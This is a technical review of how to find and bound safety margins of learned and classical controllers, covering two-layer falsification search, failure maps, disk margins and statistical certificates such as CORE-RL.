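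CMA-ES then moves its centre to the weighted average of the best three samples. With the two-part score, the new centre is at 87 per cent brake strength and a delay of 0.24 s. Its distance from the nominal point is 0.55, which is closer than any violation in the batch. With the summed score, the distance is 0.94. The true boundary is at 0.33, so both searches need more rounds.

The two-part score also lets the lower search stop at the first violation, because the score of a deviation that breaks the requirement depends only on its distance. Analysts can save more simulations by skipping any deviation farther away than the nearest one already found to break the requirement, since it can't improve the answer.

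Zhang and colleagues give further reasons for keeping the layers separate. The score of a complex system has many local low points, and they argue that a one-layer search would settle in one of them without exploring the range properly. Separate layers also let the analyst replace either optimiser, or guide the upper search with information that concerns only deviations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the published conference version that earlier falsification work also used two-layer searches, but in that work both layers looked for a bad run in one fixed system.

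### Comparing the worst runs

Γ can be a poor guide when many deviations have nearly the same value. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second signal, the similarity between the worst run under the deviation and the worst run at the nominal point. They compute it as a cosine:

similarity(δ) = (T_δ · T_0) / (‖T_δ‖ × ‖T_0‖)

T_δ and T_0 are the two runs, each written as one long list of numbers. The top line multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides by the lengths of the two lists. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional, with a positive factor, and −1 if they are exact opposites. (The paper labels this quantity "dist", although it is highest when the runs are most alike.)

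The argument starts from overfitting, a controller's tendency to fit its training parameters too closely. Under a small deviation the controller should behave much as before, so its worst run should resemble the nominal one. As the deviation grows, the runs should become less similar and the controller more likely to fail. Low similarity is therefore supposed to indicate the directions of deviation that lead to failure.

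The two CarRun deviations compared earlier, which lie about equally far from the nominal point, show the intended effect:

| Deviation (turn, speed multiplier) | Robustness value | Similarity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| [16.566, 0.409] | 0.130 | 0.900 | 1.030 |
| [15.136, 0.447] | 0.125 | 0.995 | 1.120 |

The second deviation looks slightly more dangerous by robustness alone. Zhang and colleagues add the similarity to the lower search's result, which reverses the order and turns CMA-ES towards the first deviation. They say only that this direction might be more likely to lead to a violation, and they don't report following both directions to see which one fails sooner.

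Cosine similarity ignores magnitude, which is a weakness in a safety measure. Suppose a car's sideways positions in its worst nominal run are 0, 0.5 and 1 m. A deviated run through 0, 1 and 2 m has a similarity of 1, although it strays twice as far. A run through 0, 0.5 and −0.5 m has a similarity of −0.32, although it stays closer to the centre line than the nominal run. The heuristic would also flag a controller that sensibly slows down on a slippery road, because its run would look unfamiliar.

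The sum again mixes units. Similarity ranges only from −1 to 1, so it can change the ranking on CarRun, where the two robustness values differ by 0.005, but would rarely do so for the braking car, whose scores differ by metres. Adding similarity can also lift a violation's total above zero, so the test for a violation has to use the robustness value alone.

### The 2024 experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested three methods on the six systems in their benchmark:

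- The one-layer search used an existing falsifier and minimised the sum of the normalised distance and the robustness value.
- The plain two-layer search used CMA-ES in both layers.
- The third method was the same two-layer search with similarity added to the upper objective.

Each method ran three times on each system, with a budget of 10,000 simulations per run. The two-layer searches split this budget into 100 deviations with 100 simulations each. CMA-ES usually tries six candidates per round when there are two parameters, so 100 deviations allow about 16 rounds in the upper layer. Simulation took far more time than the search algorithms, so total running times were similar.

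Each cell below gives the distance of the nearest violation, the average distance of all violations, and the number of violations in the three runs combined. Every violation comes from an actual run with a negative score, so a smaller nearest distance is a better result.

| System | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 0.300 / 0.399 / 90 | 0.285 / 0.449 / 69 | **0.256** / 0.417 / 79 |
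| Lunar-Lander | none found | 0.026 / 0.222 / 74 | **0.020** / 0.293 / 84 |
| Car-Circle | 0.143 / 0.255 / 11 | 0.102 / 0.219 / 22 | **0.068** / 0.454 / 57 |
| CarRun | 0.191 / 0.249 / 25 | 0.161 / 0.449 / 68 | **0.156** / 0.399 / 109 |
| Adaptive cruise control | not possible | **0.110** / 0.323 / 43 | 0.138 / 0.415 / 110 |
| Water tank | 0.299 / 0.443 / 300 | **0.296** / 0.454 / 54 | 0.319 / 0.533 / 45 |

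The one-layer search could not handle the cruise control problem because the falsification tool could not represent the problem's parameters. On all four systems where both methods gave results, the plain two-layer search found deviations closer to the nominal point, by 29 per cent on Car-Circle, 16 per cent on CarRun, 5 per cent on Cart-Pole and 1 per cent on the water tank.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the summed objective. A small deviation that barely violates the requirement gets a higher total than a larger one that violates it badly, so the objective does little to steer the one-layer search toward the boundary, as in the braking example. In their maps of the search space, the two-layer search's samples cluster around the boundary, where many of them are safe. They say this is why the two-layer search sometimes finds fewer violations.

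Adding similarity brought the nearest violation closer on four of the six systems, by a third on Car-Circle but by only 3 per cent on CarRun. It moved the nearest violation 8 per cent farther away on the water tank and 25 per cent farther on cruise control. The number of violations rose on five systems and the average distance rose on four, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to wider exploration. The average matters little here, since the tolerance radius depends only on the nearest violation. Judged by average distance, the one-layer search would beat the plain two-layer search on three of the four systems where they can be compared.

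CarRun also shows how much the direction of a deviation matters. The two deviations used to explain the heuristic met the requirement at distances of 0.184 and 0.190, but the search found a violation at 0.156 in another direction.

### How much the experiment supports

The one-layer and two-layer searches differed in more than the number of layers. On the systems written in Python, the one-layer search ran in PSY-TaLiRo with the dual annealing optimiser, as Zhang and colleagues report, while the two-layer search used CMA-ES. The objective may have differed too. Both searches used CMA-ES only on the water tank, where the one-layer search ran in Breach, and the distances there were 0.299 and 0.296. The larger gaps on the other systems may therefore come partly from the optimiser.

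The Lunar-Lander result supports the same conclusion. The two-layer search found a violation at a distance of 0.026, where the penalty adds only 0.026 to the total. A penalty that small is unlikely to fully explain why the one-layer search found no violation in 30,000 simulations. More likely, dual annealing failed to find a bad deviation and a bad start at the same time.

Three runs per system are also few for randomised algorithms. The table gives only the nearest violation from all three runs, so one lucky run can decide a result, and it gives no measure of the spread between runs. If similarity made no difference and had an even chance of winning on each system, it would still win on at least four of six about a third of the time. The evidence for two layers over one is somewhat better. Counting Lunar-Lander, two layers won on all five systems where the one-layer search could run, which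 would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

The problems were also mostly small. Some of the systems have three or four parameters, but the published maps are 20 × 20 grids, which cover only two at a time. At 100 simulations per cell, the 400 cells take 40,000 simulations. That is four times the budget of a single search, but it shows the whole boundary. An analyst with a fast simulator could compute the grid for two parameters instead of searching. With four parameters, the same resolution needs 160,000 cells and 16 million simulations, so a good upper search would help most there.

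Zhang and colleagues support the overfitting premise with earlier work showing that trained controllers can overfit to their simulator, but they don't measure whether the controllers in the benchmark did. They describe the training method used for the Car-Circle and CarRun controllers as more robust than the standard version. These controllers should overfit less, yet the heuristic helped most on Car-Circle. A direct test would be to train one controller with fixed parameters and another with domain randomisation, then check whether similarity helps more with the first.

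For now, the arithmetic of the summed score, as much as the table, makes a strong case for a search that treats the violation as a constraint. The similarity heuristic is worth running as a second attempt, and the result is then the nearest violation that either search finds.

### Later methods and other targets

Most later work on black-box testing does not look for the nearest violation. Corso and colleagues had divided the field into three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. None of these involves distance from a nominal point, and the tools have largely kept to these tasks. Khandait and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026*, report on the latest yearly falsification competition, where the task is still to find an input that violates the requirement, and typical tools stop at the first one. The multi-fidelity method of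 Shahrooei and colleagues, published a few months after the two-layer search, varies the parameters of the environment but minimises only the robustness value, so it does not favour small deviations.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) presents a method for finding many different failures within a fixed budget. It assumes there is a proxy that takes fewer resources to run than the target system, such as a simpler simulator. The method uses results from both to choose the next scenario, balancing the chance of a failure against coverage of varied operating conditions. It suits an engineer who wants a broad list of faults to fix.

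It also defines failure differently from strict satisfaction. A scenario fails if its average severity over repeated runs reaches a threshold, so one bad run isn't enough. If the braking car's arrival speeds are spread evenly between 9 and 11 m/s and its average score must not fall below zero, the brakes can weaken to about 67 per cent before the car fails, compared with 81 per cent under strict satisfaction. To use this method for tolerance analysis, an analyst would have to replace the average with Γ.

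Sitorus and colleagues search for likely failures, but a two-layer search could also use an adversary like theirs. They train it to steer several other ships towards a vessel with a collision-avoidance system, using a reward that discourages abrupt changes of course to keep the encounters realistic. Because the ship models are sealed, the adversary observes only part of the simulation's state, so it keeps a memory of earlier observations. After training on varied traffic, it worked across different encounters, and it could also be adapted to work against another version of the collision-avoidance system.

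The two-layer search of 2024 starts the lower search from scratch 100 times per run. Neighbouring deviations often have similar worst runs, so an adversary trained at one deviation could speed up the lower search at the next. However, Sitorus and colleagues changed the controller and the traffic but not the ship's physical parameters, so whether an adversary carries over from one deviation to another still needs testing.

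## Reading a safety margin from the deviations found

The search produces a list of deviations, each with a worst-case score. The analyst is usually asked for a single "safety margin", but at least three quantities are called that, and they can rank the same controllers differently.

Three quantities describe the safety margin. The first is the worst-case score at the nominal point, which is 2.9 m for the braking car. It measures, in the units of the requirement, how far the system is from a violation when no parameter has changed. The second is the tolerance radius, which measures, in range widths, how far the parameters can move before the system violates the requirement. The third is the tolerance set, described by how much of the deviation range it covers and in which directions it is narrow.

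Comparing the sealed unit with two hypothetical ones shows how these can disagree. The gentle unit starts braking 34 m from the obstacle and commands a deceleration of only 2 m/s². The compensating unit is the same as the sealed unit, except that it is given the delay and sends its command earlier by exactly that amount. All three units reach their braking points at up to 11 m/s, and the range widths are again 0.5 for brake strength and 0.5 s for delay.

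| Unit | Worst-case score at the nominal point | Tolerance radius | Share of the deviation range tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.9 m | 0.33 | 11% |
| Gentle | 3.75 m | 0.21 | 8% |
| Compensating | 2.9 m | 0.39 | 39% |

The gentle unit has the most room at the nominal point but the smallest radius. It needs 30.25 m to stop, so losing a tenth of its brake strength adds 3.4 m, compared with 1.3 m for the original unit. The compensating unit's radius is only 18 per cent larger than the original's, but its tolerance set is more than three times as large, so the radius alone reflects little of the improvement.

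### A violation found is an upper bound

A search reports the nearest violation it found, but there may be a nearer one. Suppose a search of the original unit stops after finding a crash at 80 per cent brake strength with no delay, a distance of 0.40. This proves that the radius is at most 0.40. The true radius is 0.33, so a longer search could lower the reported figure towards 0.33 but could not raise it.

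A weak lower search can make the figure even larger, so the result supports only the claim that the controller "fails at 0.40 or nearer". Claiming that the controller tolerates every deviation up to some distance requires a lower bound, which needs other evidence.

This also limits comparisons between controllers. If one controller's nearest known violation is at 0.3 and another's is at 0.4, the second may be more tolerant, or its search may have missed a closer violation. Equal search budgets make the comparison fairer but not conclusive, since some failing regions are harder to find than others.

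### Sweeping one parameter at a time

The simplest way to measure tolerance is to vary one parameter and leave the rest at their nominal values. At 11 m/s, sweeps of this kind gave the braking car limits of 19.3 per cent brake loss and 0.26 s of delay. As fractions of each parameter's range width, these are 0.387 and 0.527, so the smaller would be a natural choice for the radius.

Both parameters can change together, though. With x and y again standing for the brake loss and the delay in range widths, the car stops exactly at the obstacle when

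12.1/(1 − 0.5x) + 5.5y = 15

Any larger x or y causes a collision. Here are some points on this edge:

| Brake loss | Delay (s) | Distance from the nominal point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.264 | 0.527 |
| 5% | 0.206 | 0.423 |
| 10% | 0.141 | 0.346 |
| 13.5% | 0.092 | 0.327 |
| 17.5% | 0.030 | 0.355 |
| 19.3% | 0 | 0.387 |

The distance falls from both ends towards a minimum, where a straight line from the nominal point meets the edge at a right angle. For this car, that means y = x(1 − 0.5x)²/1.1. Solving this together with the equation of the edge gives x ≈ 0.27 and y ≈ 0.184, so the minimum distance is √(0.27² + 0.184²) ≈ 0.327.

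The more serious mistake is to assume that any loss up to 19.3 per cent is acceptable with any delay up to 0.26 s. About 46 per cent of the combinations within these limits fail. When both parameters are at their separate limits, the car overshoots by 2.9 m.

Sweeping one parameter at a time tends to overestimate the safety margin more as the number of parameters grows. If the edge of the safe region is flat and crosses each of k axes at the same distance r, the nearest joint violation is at distance r/√k. With four parameters, that is half the distance found by the sweeps, and with sixteen it is a quarter.

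### Reading a failure map

For two parameters, an analyst can run the lower search at every point of a grid and display the scores as a failure map. The coarse map below covers part of the braking car's range, with scores in metres and the nominal point at the top left.

| Delay (s) | 100% brakes | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −2.3 |
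| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −1.2 | −3.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −2.3 | −4.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 | −2.5 | −3.4 | −5.6 |

The edge separates the positive scores from the negative ones. Here it slants, so a loss in one parameter reduces the tolerance left in the other. If the edge were parallel to one axis, the parameter on that axis would make no difference there, as with delay for the compensating unit.

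The failing point nearest the nominal one is at 85 per cent strength and 0.1 s, a distance of 0.36, so the map alone shows only that the radius is at most 0.36. The true radius is 0.327, which falls between grid points. The 20 × 20 maps that Zhang and colleagues drew in 2023 have cells about 0.05 of a range wide, with a diagonal of about 0.07. A distance read from such a map can be wrong by about 0.07 even if every score is exact, and the map may miss a failing region smaller than a cell.

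How fast the scores change near the edge matters too. In the top row they fall by less than a metre per step until they have crossed the edge, so a car whose brakes are wearing out would stop closer and closer to obstacles before it hit one. If the score went from +2 to −5 between neighbouring cells, there would be no warning of the failure in normal service. A drop that sharp can also mean that the controller has switched to a different behaviour, so the runs on either side of it are worth replaying individually.

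### The 2023 comparison of classical and learned controllers

The 2023 study is so far the main test of these ideas on both kinds of controller. Zhang and colleagues proposed testing eight systems: the six in their later benchmark, plus Toyota's fuel controller and a lane-keeping car. They ran seven, because the lane-keeping car needed more computing power than they had.

Five of the seven tasks had both a classical and a learned controller. The two driving tasks, Car-Circle and CarRun, had only a learned one, which made twelve combinations of task and controller. Among the classical controllers, PID control sets its command from the error, the error's running total and the error's rate of change. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort for a linear model. Model predictive control (MPC) plans ahead with a model and replans at every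 step. The learned controllers were trained with standard reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, PPO, SAC, TD3 and DDPG).

For each combination, two parameters could deviate. The upper search tried 100 deviations per run, choosing them either at random or with CMA-ES, and each method had three runs.

The random runs have a second use. They sample the range evenly, so the share of deviations that failed estimates how much of the range lies outside the tolerance set. Adding up the three runs gives:

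| System | Controller | Nearest violation, random search | Nearest violation, CMA-ES | Share of random deviations that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | PID | 0.38 | 0.42 | 9% |
| Cart-Pole | learned (DQN) | 0.26 | 0.28 | 22% |
| Lunar-Lander | LQR | 0.03 | 0.04 | 24% |
| Lunar-Lander | learned (PPO) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 33% |
| Cruise control | MPC | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.3% |
| Cruise control | learned (SAC) | 0.15 | 0.11 | 18% |
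| Water tank | PID | 0.12 | 0.06 | 36% |
| Water tank | learned (TD3) | 0.34 | 0.30 | 30% |
| Fuel control | PID and learned (DDPG) | none | none | 0% |
| Car-Circle | learned (PPO) | 0.13 | 0.10 | 33% |
| CarRun | learned (PPO) | 0.15 | 0.14 | 29% |

#### Random search against CMA-ES

Zhang and colleagues conclude that CMA-ES finds small violations more efficiently than random search, because the average distance of its violations was lower in almost every case. Its lead is smaller when only the nearest violation is compared. CMA-ES found the nearer one in seven of the ten cases with violations, often by only a few hundredths, and random search did in the other three. The advantage of CMA-ES is clearest on the predictive cruise controller, whose failing region is tiny. CMA-ES found that region in all three runs, while random search hit it once in 300 tries.

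The separate runs also show how loose an upper bound can be. On Lunar-Lander with LQR, the three random runs found their nearest violations at 0.31, 0.03 and 0.24. An analyst who made only the first run would have reported a bound about ten times as large as the second run's.

Further experiments varied three or four parameters. Adding a parameter can't move the nearest violation farther away, since it can stay at its nominal value. Yet the nearest violation found for the same LQR lander was at 0.10 with three parameters, compared with 0.03 with two. If both experiments used the same scaling, the three-parameter search missed the closer failures. The share of random deviations that failed rose from 24 to 45 per cent for LQR and from 33 to 70 per cent for the learned lander.

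#### Classical against learned

The classical controllers had larger safe regions than the learned ones on Cart-Pole, Lunar-Lander and cruise control. The distance to the nearest violation found differed most on cruise control, where it was 0.64 under predictive control and 0.11 under the learned controller. On Lunar-Lander this distance was about 0.03 for both controllers, so only the size of the safe region differed.

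The order reversed on the water tank, where the PID controller failed at a distance of 0.06 and the learned controller at 0.30. Chance could explain the difference between the failing shares, 36 and 30 per cent, but the distances were well apart in every CMA-ES run. Neither controller failed on fuel control, so they can't be ranked on that system.

Zhang and colleagues also found that, under classical control, the scores often declined smoothly from the safe region to the unsafe one. Under learned control, they fluctuated locally on Cart-Pole and fell abruptly on cruise control and the water tank. The Cart-Pole PID controller was an exception among the classical controllers, with a flat safe region that ended in a sudden drop. CMA-ES did poorly there, probably because a flat region gives it no direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues suggest that if no controller can be safe under every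 deviation, designers might at least aim for one that degrades gradually.

These observations cover ten particular controllers in five pairs, and Zhang and colleagues say that comparing the two kinds was not their main purpose. Each learned controller came from one training run, and another run with a different random seed could have produced a different map. The classical controllers also depend on their tuning. Classical control had the smaller failing share in three of the four informative pairs, but if the kind of controller made no difference, it would do at least that well by chance about 31 per cent of the time. The cruise control result is solid evidence that this learned controller is more fragile than this predictive one, but it provides little evidence about learned controllers in general.

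### The margins of control theory

Control theory's gain and phase margins are based on the loop transfer function L, which describes how the plant and controller together amplify and delay a sine wave of each frequency. In *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020) multiply L by a factor f that represents the mismatch between the model and the real plant and equals 1 when the two match. The loop is on the border of instability when 1 + fL = 0 at some frequency, because a wave of that frequency then comes back unchanged after one trip round the loop.

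The gain margin is the range of positive multipliers f = g over which the loop stays stable. The phase margin is the largest phase lag the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The delay margin, in seconds, is the phase margin in radians divided by the frequency at which it occurs.

Seiler and colleagues analyze the loop L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10), where s is the variable of the transfer function. By a standard test for third-order systems, the loop multiplied by g is stable as long as 10 × 10 is greater than 10 + 25g, so its gain margin runs from 0 to 3.6. Its phase margin is 29.1° at 1.78 radians per second, which makes the delay margin about 0.29 s.

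Each of these margins changes one thing at a time and so has the weakness of the single-parameter sweep. The disk margin allows gain and phase to change together. In its symmetric form, the factor is

f = (2 + z)/(2 − z)

where z is any complex number of size less than α. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable for every such f. For the example it is 0.46, which guarantees stability for any gain between 0.63 and 1.59, or for any phase shift up to 25.8°, and for every combination inside the disk.

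Seiler and colleagues find that a factor just outside the disk, 1.128 − 0.483j, destabilises the loop (j is the square root of −1). This factor raises the gain by 23 per cent and adds a phase lag of 23°. Without the lag, the gain would have to rise by 260 per cent to destabilise the loop, so a small lag removes most of the tolerance to increased gain.

They also give a more extreme loop, with a phase margin of 45° and a gain margin from 0.2 to 2.1. Both margins would look comfortable in a specification, yet a small simultaneous change in gain and phase destabilises the loop. They note that controllers designed by hand with graphical methods rarely had enough freedom to produce such a loop. Automated optimisation over a rich class of controllers can improve both separate margins while reducing the joint margin. Training a neural network is this kind of optimisation, which is a good reason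 to search over joint deviations when testing learned controllers.

Systems with several inputs have the same problem across channels. The usual check perturbs one channel and keeps the others unchanged, and Seiler and colleagues warn that its results can be overly optimistic.

#### An actuator multiplier gives an empirical gain margin

The braking car's brake strength g multiplies the controller's command, as f does when it is a plain gain, so the range of g over which the requirement holds is an empirical gain margin. Its lower limit is 0.807, and it has no upper limit because stronger brakes only leave more room. Similarly, the limit of 0.26 s is an empirical delay margin. CarRun's speed and turn multipliers are gains in two channels, so a joint search over them tests combined changes that the one-channel check misses.

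The classical margin ends where the loop becomes unstable, whereas the empirical margin ends where a run breaks the requirement. A stable loop can still break the requirement, as when the braking car hits the obstacle without ever oscillating.

The opposite can also happen, because a slow instability may not show before a simulated run ends. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for a cart-pole whose pole weighed from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. One was an unconstrained recurrent network added to a classical controller. With a light pole, it behaved almost like a provably stable design for the length of the training runs, then diverged when the run continued. It might have met an "always" requirement checked only over the training length. Analysts should therefore repeat some passing deviations with runs several times longer.

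Classical design does not guarantee a margin either. Barbara and colleagues use a known example of a linear controller that works from noisy measurements and is optimal for the nominal plant. Its gain and phase margins become arbitrarily small as the noise and the penalty on errors grow, so almost any change to the plant can destabilise the closed loop.

### Neural controllers with proven margins

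A designer who has the network's weights and a model of the plant can build a margin into the controller during training. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) describes a method that alternates between two steps. The first is an ordinary reinforcement learning step that raises the reward. The second checks whether the required disk margin can still be proved and, if it can't, moves the weights to a nearby setting for which it can.

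They tested this on a cart that carries a flexible rod, requiring a disk margin of 0.353. That guarantees stability for actuator gains from about 0.70 to 1.43 and for phase shifts up to 20°. The network controller reached a reward of about 2,250, compared with about 3,000 for networks without the requirement and about 1,500 for a linear controller with the same guarantee. The requirement therefore reduced the network's reward by about a quarter, but the network still earned about 50% more than the linear controller. The proof applies to a simplified model with a rigid rod, while training used the flexible one.

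A later method handles nonlinear plants more directly. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) certifies a controller for a pendulum with limited torque. The proof covers all starting states in a region and every actuator gain from 0.75 to 1.25, even if the gain changes over time. That region is 10.2 times as large as the one certified by an older technique based on matrix inequalities. Most of the increase came from a better proof. Before any further training, the new verifier certified a region 7.6 times as large as the older technique did for the same controller.

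This takes more computing time, 115 minutes compared with about two seconds for a controller with eight neurons. An outsider can get only the empirical margin for a vendor's sealed unit.

### Measured margins in 2026

Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, compare the classical margins of four learned controllers with those of a linear-quadratic one that also corrects accumulated error. They trained the learned controllers (DDPG, TD3, PPO and TD-MPC2) on the same objective that the classical design minimises. The gain margins below are converted from decibels into the factor by which the gain can rise:

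| System | Gain margin, classical | Gain margin, learned | Delay margin, classical | Delay margin, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | 100 | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.70 s | 0.70 to 1.61 s |
| Two masses joined by a spring | 11 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 0.17 s | 0.25 to 0.52 s |
| Underwater vehicle | 18 | 4.6 to 6.6 | 0.69 s | 0.32 to 0.42 s |

The classical controller tolerated a much larger increase in gain than the learned controllers on all three systems. On the spring, however, every learned controller tolerated more delay, up to three times as much, which a ranking by gain margin alone would not show. The gain figures also cover only increases in gain, so they do not measure tolerance to weak actuators, which are the danger for the braking car.

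Theory is also weak on delay. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, finds that most learning methods designed for delays rely on measured improvement and offer no formal guarantee of stability. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) trains the policy without delay and adds a Smith predictor at deployment. This classical device uses a model of the plant to compensate for a constant delay, so it depends on the model being right. The compensating unit does roughly the same for the braking car.

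Agyei and colleagues then made the underwater vehicle's test harder by commanding a large turn, which drove the rudder to its limits of angle and speed, and by adding fast dynamics that the design had ignored. The classical controller, which had the best margins on this vehicle, produced growing oscillations. All four learned controllers stayed stable, although two of them overshot by 46 and 58 per cent. Linear margins are calculated as if the actuator always follows the controller's commands. When the rudder reached its limit, the classical controller kept accumulating error that it could not correct.

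The classical controller in this test had none of the standard remedies for that build-up, and it used the same weights on every system. The learned controllers' results come from the best of five training runs, which also favours them. Agyei and colleagues report how much the five runs varied in speed and overshoot on the underwater vehicle, but not how much their margins varied. They define both margins through a transfer function, which a neural network as a whole doesn't have, so the learned controllers' margins presumably describe a linear approximation near one operating point. A large manoeuvre can take the controller well away from that point.

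## What can be claimed when no violation is found

Many searches end without finding a violation. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya et al., 2021) describes falsifiers as best-effort methods that guarantee nothing once the simulation budget runs out. It calls this a major limitation that keeps falsification from being used in certification.

### Why an empty search result proves nothing

An optimiser uses earlier scores to choose its next tests, so it can miss a failure that those scores don't indicate. Suppose a software fault in the braking car's sealed unit prevents any braking when the car arrives at a speed between 9.40 and 9.41 m/s. At all other speeds, the score falls smoothly as the car gets faster. CMA-ES therefore moves towards 11 m/s and stays there, and a larger budget only adds more runs close to 11 m/s.

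Real searches miss much easier targets. On Lunar-Lander, the one-layer search of Zhang and colleagues found no violations, while their two-layer search found 74. Some global optimisers are proven to find the worst point eventually, but Pedrielli and colleagues note that they often need a great many evaluations. The proof is therefore no reason to trust a search that stopped after 10,000 runs.

### What independent random runs support

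Random runs are worse at finding failures, but they support a claim about the failure rate when they find none. Let p be the share of all runs that fail. If the analyst draws n runs independently, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5 per cent and n = 59, that chance is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent, and a higher p makes it smaller. After 59 clean runs, either the failure rate is below 5 per cent or something with less than a 5 per cent chance has happened. Statisticians express this as 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent.

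Solving (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 for n gives the number of clean runs needed for any other rate:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If n random runs produce no violation, they rule out a failure rate above about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. This bound doesn't depend on how many parameters the system has or how its controller works. For the faulty unit above, which fails in 0.5 per cent of arrivals, 598 random runs have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the fault that CMA-ES would never find.

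A claim about the failure rate never establishes strict satisfaction. With brakes at 80 per cent strength, about 2.3 per cent of the braking car's runs end in a crash, but there is still about a one-in-four chance that 59 random runs would all pass. The analyst would then correctly report a failure rate below 5 per cent, even though the car hits the obstacle whenever it arrives at 11 m/s. The rate also applies only to the distribution of arrival speeds that the analyst sampled.

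#### Why runs from a search don't count

The formula applies only to independent runs drawn from the distribution that the claim is about. A search chooses each run from the results of earlier ones and concentrates its runs in part of the space, so they meet neither condition.

Clean runs from a search would count for more than random ones if the search were heading towards the failures, but an empty result gives no evidence that it was. CMA-ES could easily make 2,995 clean runs of the faulty unit near 11 m/s. Applying the formula to those runs would wrongly rule out a failure rate above 0.1 per cent, when the true rate is 0.5 per cent.

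Repeating a random test until it passes also invalidates the result. If the true failure rate is 5 per cent, one batch of 59 runs has a 4.8 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of twenty batches passes is 63 per cent. The analyst should fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them. A sensible plan is to search first and, if the search finds nothing, to do a separate set of new random runs.

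### A certificate for a sealed policy

*CORE-RL*, published in October 2026, turns this kind of bound into an acceptance test for a policy that a vendor supplies only as a program or a remote service. The test sends observations to the policy, receives actions, and counts failed episodes.

An episode fails if the policy doesn't achieve the task or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget, set at 100 in the main experiments. One result shows why the test needs both conditions. A four-legged robot trained with TRPO, a method without safety constraints, exceeded the budget in 99.8 per cent of episodes. With sensor noise added, it never exceeded the budget but failed the task in 94 per cent of episodes.

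*CORE-RL* runs 10,000 independent episodes for each combination of policy and noise level. Some episodes usually fail, so it uses the Clopper-Pearson bound instead of the zero-failure formula. The bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing no more failures than were observed falls to a chosen level, such as 10 per cent for 90 per cent confidence. With no failures, it reduces to the zero-failure formula. Showing with 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 5 per cent takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 306 with ten and 2,275 with a hundred. The closer the true rate is to the threshold, the more episodes are needed.

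Testing more noise levels raises the chance that at least one certificate is wrong. For nine independent certificates, each with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, that chance can reach 61 per cent. *CORE-RL* applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 10 per cent by the number of settings. With nine settings, each bound may have at most a 1.1 per cent chance of being wrong. This raises the number of clean episodes needed only from 45 to 88. A setting passes if its corrected upper bound is at most 5 per cent.

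#### One policy, nine settings

The experiments cover three simulated robots, each with four policies. Only two of the twelve policies pass without noise. Both come from TRPO-Lagrangian, a training method that adjusts a penalty on safety cost to keep the cost near a limit. One of them steers a robot to a goal in the task SafetyPointGoal. These are its results with normally distributed noise, measured as a fraction of each signal's range:

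| Action noise | Sensor noise | Failed episodes | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.9% | 3.3% | pass |
| 0.05 | 0 | 3.1% | 3.5% | pass |
| 0.10 | 0 | 3.0% | 3.4% | pass |
| 0 | 0.05 | 38.9% | 40.0% | fail |
| 0 | 0.10 | 67.4% | 68.5% | fail |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 68.2% | 69.2% | fail |

The other three settings combine both kinds of noise and also fail. Action noise makes almost no difference to this policy, but the smaller amount of sensor noise raises its failure rate about fourteenfold, so a buyer who tested only with action noise would have accepted the policy.

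The same policy passes every test with "adversarial" noise of up to 0.06, and fails in 2.9 per cent of episodes when that noise affects only its sensors. With uniform random sensor noise of 0.05, it fails in 25 per cent. Adversarial noise with a higher limit should cause at least as many failures as random noise, so either the two noise scales differ or the attack is weak. Passing the adversarial tests is therefore not good evidence that the policy tolerates sensor noise.

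The verdict also depends heavily on the safety budget. Averaged over the nine adversarial settings, the upper bound for this policy is 3.3 per cent with a budget of 100, 20 per cent with a budget of 50, and 48 per cent with a budget of 25, which was also the cost limit during training.

#### The reward bounds

*CORE-RL* also gives a lower bound on the average reward, using Hoeffding's inequality:

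average reward ≥ sample mean − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

Here a and b are the lowest and highest rewards an episode could earn, N is the number of episodes and δ is the permitted chance of error. In SafetyPointGoal, the policy above averages 21.7 without noise, and its bound is −278.3. The gap of 300 implies an assumed reward range of about 20,000, which is very large for a task that averages about 22. With sensor and action noise both at 0.10, the average reward falls to 0.95 and the bound only to −299.0, so the bound is too loose to distinguish a working policy from a broken one. On the four-legged robot, where rewards average 2,863, the same gap leaves a useful bound of 2,563.

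#### Between the grid points

The correction for multiple tests in *CORE-RL* covers only the settings tested, although the paper calls the passing settings a "certified region". Random episodes at one noise level are no evidence about another. In SafetyPointGoal, for example, the failure rate crosses 5 per cent somewhere between sensor noise of 0 and 0.05. An engineer choosing a sensor needs to know where, but the grid has no point between those two values.

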